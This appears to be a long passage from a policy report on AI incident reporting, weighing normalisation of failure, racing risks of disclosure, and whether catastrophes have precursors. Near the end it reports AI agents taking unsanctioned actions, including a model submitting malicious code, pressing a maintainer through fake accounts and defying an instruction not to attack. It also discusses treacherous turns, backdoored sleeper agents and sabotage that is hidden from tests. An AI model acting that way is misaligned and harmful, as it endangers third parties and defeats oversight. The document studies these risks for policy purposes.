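Officials can become used to failure too, as the FAA staff who reviewed close calls near Washington may have done.

American officials have reacted more strongly to AI incidents as disclosures have continued. California decided in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported, but it sued OpenAI in November. In October the White House responded to the visa applications by demanding disclosure of all incidents, and Hoefer notes that Philadelphia's police complained of a two-month delay over a single false tip. The October incidents did less damage than the July breach, so if frequent reporting made failure seem normal, the response should have been milder.

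But these were different offices, most of them were still new to AI incidents, and none has yet had to read thousands of reports. If officials received 20,000 a year and spent ten hours on each, they would need about 120 full-time staff. A smaller office would have to decide quickly which reports to ignore, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no standard classification of AI incidents to help it. There is also no agreed rule for whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Under pressure, staff would probably set aside whatever looked familiar, as NASA did with its O-ring problems.

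### Among the public

In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, the commentator Jason Millar (2026) listed two months of alarming AI news, including Google's admission on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, and complained that none of it was waking people up. Eight days earlier, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observed that warnings about existential risk were increasingly reaching the broader public.

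The polls fit the second account better. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few seem to think AI development should stop altogether, since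 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow it down.

So the public was not indifferent after a summer of disclosures. But the polls were taken within a few weeks of each other and asked different questions, so they can't show a trend from July to October. The incidents also weren't the only cause for concern. In the same weeks, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and midterm candidates argued about data centres.

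Concern about AI is also different from attention to incidents, since a voter could grow more worried each month while skipping the news about the latest escape. Some headlines had already begun to group incidents, with "six more" in September and "four more" in October, but that might reflect either fading interest or just how OpenAI disclosed them. We can't tell from the available data whether the public is getting used to AI incidents.

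### When nobody reports

Failures can come to seem normal without any reports. Worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, but Vaughan found no similar series about the foam that destroyed Columbia. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the design stage, so it treated foam strikes as a maintenance job, and hardly anyone described them as dangerous.

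The same could happen in an AI laboratory. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. The public knows about Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in filtering only because the company published it. Vaughan describes how newcomers who object to a risky habit may go along with it once they learn that "this is the way we do it here". An outsider reading a report is under less pressure to agree.

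Normalisation is therefore a weak argument against having a reporting law. It could make a mandate worse than no mandate if officials acted like NASA's reviewers, accepting each company's account and declaring the risk acceptable. This could realistically happen under the present state laws, which don't require officials to investigate, but the remedy is to give officials better reports and a way to check what companies tell them.

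### Designs that resist the effect

Officials could write severity criteria before the reports arrive and score each event by the harm it could plausibly have done. NASA's engineers in effect compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted, so the standard drifted. With fixed criteria, the hundredth escape from a test environment gets the same score as the first if the danger is the same. If officials later have good reason to revise the criteria, they should rescore old cases so that people can see what changed.

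A report should also stay open until someone has verified a fix. Hoefer writes that the voluntary federal practices already advise companies to find the root cause and strengthen controls before a system resumes work. If a company decides to live with a flaw instead, a named executive could sign an acceptance that expires after 90 days. A third occurrence could trigger an outside review, so that repetition makes a flaw harder to accept. But strict closure rules give staff a reason not to call something an incident, so officials would need to check a sample of the events that companies did not report.

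After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring problems that the agency's engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan wondered whether the centre would have enough influence to overturn long-held beliefs. The investigators had wanted an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. An equivalent for AI would need access to the models and the ability to run its own tests.

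Regulators could test these designs by planting invented incidents among the real reports. An official would read one as their tenth report and a disguised version of equal severity as their five-hundredth. If the official gives the second a lower score, they have become used to failure. Randomly assigning some officials to use fixed criteria would show whether the criteria prevent this. The same experiment could compare how often officials request more information when the form includes a question about luck and when it doesn't.

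Inside companies, the most useful figure would be the share of repeated failures that end in a verified fix rather than a signed decision to accept the risk. For the public, a pollster could ask the same questions every month, first showing a random half of the sample a short account of the latest incident. If these accounts raised concern less and less over a year, even though the incidents were no milder, people would be getting used to them.

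## Does disclosing capabilities spread danger or speed the race?

A disclosure can also do harm when attackers or competitors take it seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of harm from spreading true information an "information hazard". A company that publishes an unrepaired flaw in hospital software helps anyone who wants to attack a hospital, and a company that explains how it trained a better hacking model helps others build their own.

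A competitor can react to much less information than copying or misuse requires. Suppose a company announces only that its unreleased model is far ahead of everyone else's. Nobody can copy anything from that announcement, but a rival may decide that it can't spend another month on safety tests. Deleting the technical details from a report prevents copying and misuse but does nothing about this race effect, because rivals still learn that the company is ahead.

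### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how the company restricted access to the model, started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems, and kept the details of unrepaired flaws out of the announcement. Anthropic reported those details through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. This works well for software because someone is usually responsible for fixing a flaw, and the repair often takes only weeks or months. Publishing the details after the repair does little harm.

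Doing the same is harder for cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had told the American government about weaknesses they had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted the two companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

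The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Banks, phone makers and governments can take years to replace a widely used method of encryption, and they won't start until someone tells them to. Since a weakness may not stay secret, keeping it quiet protects them only if somebody uses the time to prepare a replacement.

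It also matters who receives the disclosure, because the NSA protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer to leave a weakness open. The state laws didn't clearly require either company to report these findings, because a mathematical discovery that has hurt nobody isn't a critical safety incident.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

The race effect is hard to observe, so much of the argument about it relies on mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models.

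Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so cutting safety by 0.1 raises the score as much as adding 0.1 of capability. The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

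A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team has an even chance of winning if neither knows its own or the other's capability. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/2, but it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. At full safety the gain and the loss exactly cancel, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

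If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is *s* = *c*/2. Weak teams take large risks to compete, which strong teams don't need to do. A team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75% risk of disaster, while a team with 1.8 accepts 10%. The stronger team always wins, and the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible winners, is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its lead, Δ. The other team gets nothing by losing, so it would give up almost all its safety to win. The leader can be sure of winning only if its own safety is no higher than Δ. With a lead of 0.3, it runs a 70% risk of disaster, and it can afford full safety only with a lead of 1 or more. The overall risk is

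∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12,

or about 42%. The table adds two other cases, calculated from the same formulas.

| What each team knows | Strong enmity, capability matters (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Strong enmity, capability matters far more (*e* = 1, *µ* = 10) | Milder enmity, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 1.3% | 78% |
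| Everyone's capability | 42% | 9.7% | 67% |

The paper's often-cited finding that ignorance is always safest comes from the top row, where teams don't even know their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but it poorly describes a laboratory that constantly tests its own models. A disclosure law moves the teams from the middle row to the bottom one. That raises the risk in the first two columns, by a factor of seven in one of them, and lowers it in the last.

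The model also leaves out most of the reasons for a disclosure law. It includes no government that could act on the disclosures, and its teams can't agree to slow down. The teams learn about each other's capabilities, whereas safety frameworks are supposed to disclose precautions.

### When information makes a race safer

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They varied how decisive the race was, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. They found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners to win. On balance, they found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races.

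It is unclear how much a lead in the AI race is worth. A company with the second-best model can still sell it, which suggests that a small lead isn't worth much. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent. People who expect this have the most reason to fear capability disclosures, but they often also want early warning of dangerous capabilities.

A closer race can also be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that between highly adversarial states, the shared risk can fall when the weaker one catches up, because a state desperate to catch up may use a technology before making it safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar finding in its title. If the same is true of companies, the harm from an announcement depends on whether it convinces rivals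 that they are behind.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separately assessed openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the longer term, he worried that openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities would narrow the gap between competitors, so that a developer that took time over safety would lose the race. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals looked good in both the short and long term. His assessment also depended on whose welfare counts, because faster progress could benefit people alive today at some risk to future generations.

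Bostrom's distinction fits the mandates fairly well. Rivals learn mostly about precautions and thresholds from a safety framework, but they learn about capabilities from a report on an unreleased model. It would be strange to reject the framework because of a danger that comes from the report.

### Safety warnings that competitors also read

Some warnings about a danger unavoidably reveal a laboratory's progress to its competitors. When Anthropic warned that Mythos could find serious software flaws, it also revealed to OpenAI and Google that it had built such a model. Ding models a laboratory that has solid evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who defend against it. A competitor sees the warning, infers that the laboratory may be ahead, and decides whether to bring forward its own next training run.

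The laboratory with the most valuable lead loses most if a competitor speeds up, so it has the strongest reason to keep quiet. In Ding's numerical example, which uses invented figures, 18% of the advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the other laboratories with such evidence. This supports a mandate, because the laboratories whose models matter most tend not to publish warnings voluntarily.

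But the example also shows how a mandate could backfire. One project in five finds a real danger, and the chance of an accident is then 10%. A public warning lets defenders prepare, which lowers that chance by 3 percentage points. A confidential warning reaches fewer defenders and lowers it by 2 points. A competitor that rushes raises it by 4 points. The last two rows of the table below extend Ding's example to legal duties, using the same figures.

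| Rule | Share of public warnings that make the competitor rush | Overall chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | – | 3.60% |
| Voluntary public warnings | 61% | 3.58% |
| Voluntary warnings, public or confidential | 8% | 3.44% |
| Law requires every warning to be public | 100% | 3.80% |
| Law requires every warning to be confidential | – | 3.20% |

In this example, publishing every warning is worse than having no warnings. Under voluntary reporting, the competitor knows that the most advanced laboratories often stay silent, so a warning is weaker evidence that its author is ahead. A law that forces everyone to publish removes that doubt, and the competitor always rushes.

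The result depends heavily on how the competitor reacts. If *x* is the share of public warnings that cause a rush, publishing reduces the risk from a real danger by 3 − 4*x* points, compared with 2 points for a confidential report. Publishing is better than a confidential report when *x* is below a quarter, and worse than saying nothing when *x* is above three-quarters. If competitors never reacted, a public mandate would be the best rule, with a 3.0% chance of an accident. It would also do well if proof of the danger scared the competitor into taking more care, a possibility Ding's model includes.

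### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it couldn't publish

The speed of a company's own research is about the most sensitive capability information it could disclose. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data about their training, and interviewed staff. Brinsa reports that the access lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

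Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A year's worth of progress at the earlier pace would take about nine months at 1.3 and four months at 3.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and put AI's share of the speed-up at roughly 80% by October, though it called that figure subjective.

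In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, research overall may speed up by less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

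That is a reasonable ground for withholding a training method. It is a weaker reason for withholding an analysis of bottlenecks (the things that might stop the acceleration from continuing), which Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted. Without that analysis, readers can't tell whether a doubled pace is likely to double again or level off, which matters more for policy than whether the present figure is 1.8 or 2.2. Part of the analysis might well have revealed methods. But commercial secrecy and public safety were both reasons for the same deletions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

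METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had allowed the study at all, and supported a call for Congress to subpoena the company for the full version.

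The redactions also addressed only one of the two harms. They kept rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but every rival could still learn from the headline that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before. If the race effect were very strong, publishing that conclusion would have been more dangerous than publishing any other sentence in the document.

### Has a disclosure changed what a rival did?

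The Mythos announcement gave competitors a real advance to react to. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Sam Altman dismissed the presentation as "fear-based marketing". Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity models.

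But OpenAI had been running that programme since February, and Ding concludes that the public record isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders better tools also isn't the same as cutting safety tests. Because Anthropic published benchmark results along with the warning, nobody can tell whether a reaction was to the warning or to the scores.

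A better documented case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a laboratory can redirect its researchers very quickly when it thinks somebody else is ahead, but not that the laboratory took less care. Rumours also prompted the effort, and no disclosure law would have prevented them.

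There is good evidence that rivals watch each other, but no public case in which a safety disclosure made a competitor cut its precautions. Such cases may have happened without becoming public, because a company that shortened its tests to catch up would be unlikely to announce its reason.

### What secrecy does to a race

Secrecy has its own dangers, because people who don't know what a rival has may imagine the worst. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and official forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25. This correction could have slowed the race, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Correcting an exaggerated fear is therefore clearly not enough to slow a race, though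 it may be necessary.

Companies that want to stop also need to see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that make more money by having better technology than their rivals, but the most advanced technology exposes all of them to the same disaster. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the others do. If firms can't properly observe whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will give up first. A public, checkable record of pauses would help such firms while revealing hardly anything about how to build an AI model.

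Sharing can also be part of a deal to prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* models one in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such deals can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, they prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A government trying to arrange such a deal would need to know how large the gap is.

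Another reply is that rivals already know most of what companies would disclose. They can test any model a company sells, hire its staff and hear the rumours. This is convincing for released models, since competitors could find out within days most of what is in the transparency reports that the state laws require on deployment. It is less convincing for models a company uses only internally. METR's data included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders couldn't learn from watching product launches.

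### Redactions and leaks

The state laws keep most sensitive information from competitors, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks go only to officials. But a limited release like that of Mythos would probably count as deployment and require a public transparency report, so the law could make a company publish information it would rather keep from rivals. The company could still redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

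Those grounds for redaction are broad enough to let companies hide too much. Almost any fact about a dangerous capability bears on public safety, including facts that embarrass the company. The company has to keep the full text, but in California and New York no official has to compare it with the published version. Auditors in Illinois will be able to make that comparison from 2028. Legislators could also borrow METR's rule and require a company to state whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the risk. Readers should be able to distinguish the removal of two paragraphs on training methods from the removal of evidence that safeguards failed.

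Sending the full text to a government, however, creates a risk of theft. In January 2024 intruders got into an online tool that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, used to collect security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders took anything, but it had to warn the companies that they might have. Attackers also target independent evaluators such as METR, which announced in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed the organisation.

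Each additional recipient of a report adds to the risk of a leak. If five authorities each held a copy, and each had a 1% chance of a serious leak every year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 40%. Officials can reduce the risk by leaving the most dangerous details with the developer and reading them there, or by deleting them after acting on the report, much as NASA did with pilots' names.

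### Matching the information to the recipient

In the paper that IAPS summarised, Noam Kolt and nine colleagues propose sharing different kinds of information with different groups. Only governments would receive details of how companies build and use their models, including planned training runs and the computing resources behind them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous behaviour but not the model's architecture, training methods or data.

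Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, so that a company couldn't learn from its rivals' failures while hiding its own. The government bodies that take part would need good security, technical competence, the power to act and independence, and few agencies have shown all four. Access could also be limited within government, so that a report on biological weapons, for example, would go only to the agency that deals with them.

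Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A new technique for making a model follow instructions, for instance, improves both safety and capability. A bigger problem is that the proposal includes evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and long-term planning, among the risks that other developers should hear about. This evidence is useful for defence, but it could also prompt a rival to speed up. For unreleased models, it would be safer to tell competitors what to guard against without telling them whose model can do it or how well. Competitors may still guess whose model it is, because there are so few leading laboratories.

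The table modifies the proposal to take the race effect into account.

| Information | Main danger in publishing it | Safest first recipient | What the public can safely have |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw in someone's software | Attackers use it | Whoever can repair it | Full details after the repair |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Attackers use it for years | A small group able to plan a replacement | Advice to start replacing it, then the details |
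| Output that would help make a weapon | Misuse, with no date after which it is harmless | A few specialists with security clearance | Whether safeguards blocked it in tests |
| Training methods and planned training runs | Rivals copy them | One secure government body, if it needs them | A general description |
| What an unreleased model can do | Rivals hurry | One secure government body and an independent evaluator | A broad risk category, with scores on release |
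| How fast AI is speeding up research | Rivals hurry | The same two | An estimate with its range, and a list of missing evidence |
| How an agent escaped its test environment | Some misuse | Anyone it affected, then government and all developers | The cause and the fix, without the exploit |
| Safety frameworks, safeguards and pauses | Very little | Everyone | All of it, except details that would help someone get round a safeguard |

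The estimate of research speed is the hardest row to decide. I would not trust any model of racing enough to keep that figure secret, because legislators can't prepare for fast progress they don't know about.

### What would settle the question

Ding suggests comparing when a rival acted with what it had planned before the disclosure. A regulator could ask each large developer to file a sealed schedule of its training runs, safety tests and releases every three months. After an announcement like the one about Mythos, an investigator could open the schedules and see who had brought a training run forward or shortened a test. Expanding defenders' access shouldn't count as racing. If rivals kept to their schedules after several major disclosures, disclosure would appear to have little effect on the race. If they repeatedly cut weeks from their safety tests, developers should disclose capabilities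 only to governments.

Even ten public warnings without a rush would not quite rule out the quarter in Ding's example, because the true share of warnings that lead to a rush could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ten comparable warnings may not occur for years, so internal emails and interviews with the people who made the decisions would be more useful than a count.

Misuse of disclosed information is easier to trace. Security researchers can record whether attacks on a particular flaw begin before or after a company publishes it, and whether the owner had fixed it by then. To find the source of a leak, a developer could change a few harmless words in each authority's copy of a disclosure. If the text later became public, its wording would show which copy had leaked.

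## Do catastrophic failures give warning first?

Incident reports can prevent a catastrophe only if something worth reporting happens before it. In the first worked example, the reporting mandate did no better than having no rule when the risk was high and there was no warning. The case for the mandates therefore depends heavily on how often large failures have a precursor, an earlier, smaller event that shares part of the cause.

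### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for about 25 minutes before the operators realised what was wrong and shut a second valve behind the stuck one.

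They had good reason to be confused. Steam was forming in the cooling system and pushing water towards the main gauge, so the gauge showed the level rising to its maximum while the total amount of water fell. Luckily, the reactor was only six months old and running at 9% of full power.

Joe Kelly, who worked for Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, said in testimony published by the NRC that he believed he heard about the event the day it happened. On 1 November he suggested in a memo that the company tell its other customers. The commentator Jack Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that the operator training department dismissed the idea, saying the operators had done the right thing and everything had turned out fine. Bert Dunn, the head of emergency cooling, who had discussed the problem with Kelly, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978. The presidential commission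 that later investigated Three Mile Island found that the company had not passed the warning on to its customers.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor from the same company was running at almost full power. The operators misread the same gauge and cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody shut the second valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The two events began almost identically, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an essay by Derivan, who supervised the shift at Davis-Besse.

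Davis-Besse reported its event within two weeks. The plant then installed a relay that was missing from the valve's controls, watched for false signals and planned extra alarms. These sensible repairs didn't help operators at other plants, who still didn't know that the gauge could mislead them.

### Scoring near misses instead of counting them

After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a programme to look for the next Davis-Besse. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works. Analysts put each event into a model of the plant where it happened and calculate how close the plant came to damaging its core. If something has upset the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate

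P(core damage | the upset and the equipment failures that came with it).

If equipment was broken but nothing upset the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted:

P(core damage with the fault) − P(core damage without it).

An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of it leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The most recent on its list is from 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where damage to the lid of the reactor vessel and several other faults together created a chance of about one in 170.

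Most reports turn out to matter very little. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts discarded 141 of them at the first screening and ended up with ten precursors, including one for which the plant had filed no event report. Over ten years the programme found 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried roughly 67 times as much risk as one of the others, so a simple count of precursors would be a poor measure of how dangerous the decade had been.

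Regulators can't yet score AI incidents this way. Engineers know which pumps and valves have to fail before a reactor core melts, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a partial substitute. Before releasing a model, a developer would set out, claim by claim, its argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find software flaws, a single case of the model doing so would be reportable.

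This would find precursors much better than the state laws' definition does, as long as the developer's argument covers the right dangers. It wouldn't give officials a probability. Ortega also designed it for models already in public use, but many of the 2026 incidents happened in testing.

### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City refinery

Much of the popular belief that small accidents warn of larger ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths at the top by reducing the minor accidents at the bottom.

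Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich's original data no longer exist and that later editions of the book changed what the ratio described. He has also pointed out that between 1999 and 2003, the number of small American insurance claims fell by about a third, while the number of the most expensive fell by only 7%. If minor and major injuries had the same causes, both numbers should have fallen by similar proportions. Handrails and safety boots prevent many minor injuries but don't make an explosion less likely.

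The standard example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers starting up a distillation tower put far too much liquid into it. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. BP's managers had treated that rate as a measure of safety.

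But Texas City did have precursors. The board counted eight serious releases from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, and found that the tower had often held too much liquid during earlier start-ups. Managers would have been much more likely to prevent the explosion if they had tracked overfilled towers as carefully as injuries. Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, which are dangerous conditions in a system, from the near misses and harm that can result from them. The tower was a hazard every time workers overfilled it, even when nothing escaped.

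An official who judged AI safety by the state laws' mostly harm-based categories of incident would be repeating BP's mistake.

### The argument that the worst failure won't have a precursor

The nuclear record could be a poor guide to AI failures because a capable AI system, unlike a valve, might behave differently when it is being inspected. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz concluded that such comparisons can be useful even where the two fields differ, partly because they show what won't work.

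In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a danger he called the "treacherous turn". An AI system might have aims that people would reject, and be capable enough to work out that they would shut it down or retrain it if they knew. While it is weak, its best way to achieve those aims is to behave well. Once it is too powerful to stop, it no longer has that reason. Until then it behaves just as a safe system would, so its good record is no evidence of whether it is safe.

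Bostrom also imagined a scenario in which early AI systems cause accidents because they are clumsy, and better ones cause fewer. Observers reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and this holds for each new system until one breaks the pattern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. If they are right, even a complete and honest incident record would describe a different kind of system from the one that could kill everyone. They accept that there may be "warning shots", smaller disasters that alert the public, but they doubt that people would use them well without preparing in advance.

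Some experiments support the idea that good behaviour can hide a problem. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a chosen cue appeared, and reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no sabotage when it tested whether three Anthropic models would undermine safety research. It warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only "when confident of success", which its tests might miss.

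### Why weaker systems might fail first

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, answered part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that there may be a first critical attempt that has to succeed, but objected that people can still learn from experiments and failures before it.

Hiding bad aims also takes skill. A model would have to understand that its aims conflict with its developer's, judge correctly when it was safe to act on them, and never make a mistake. Less capable models should be worse at this, so some should reveal their aims by accident. Suppose developers train 50 models with bad aims over several years, and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing them. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

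Failures in different companies' models might not be independent, because the companies use similar training methods and their models could share the same blind spots or the same caution. Training models not to repeat the failures developers see could also leave mainly the failures developers don't see. The period when models misbehave clumsily enough to be noticed could also be short. If it lasts only six months, an annual summary of incidents may arrive after it has ended.

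Whether warnings come before catastrophic failures depends partly on how fast AI improves, so someone who expects slow progress has better reasons to rely on incident reports.

### AISI's July case and its replays

The 2026 incidents are the best evidence so far that AI systems fail visibly before they are capable of a catastrophe. One happened while AISI was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

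In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't show how often such incidents would occur in ordinary use. But AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

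In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the case in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

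They also measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 100 invented scenarios. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver the code | Main reason for stopping in other runs, according to its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
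| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
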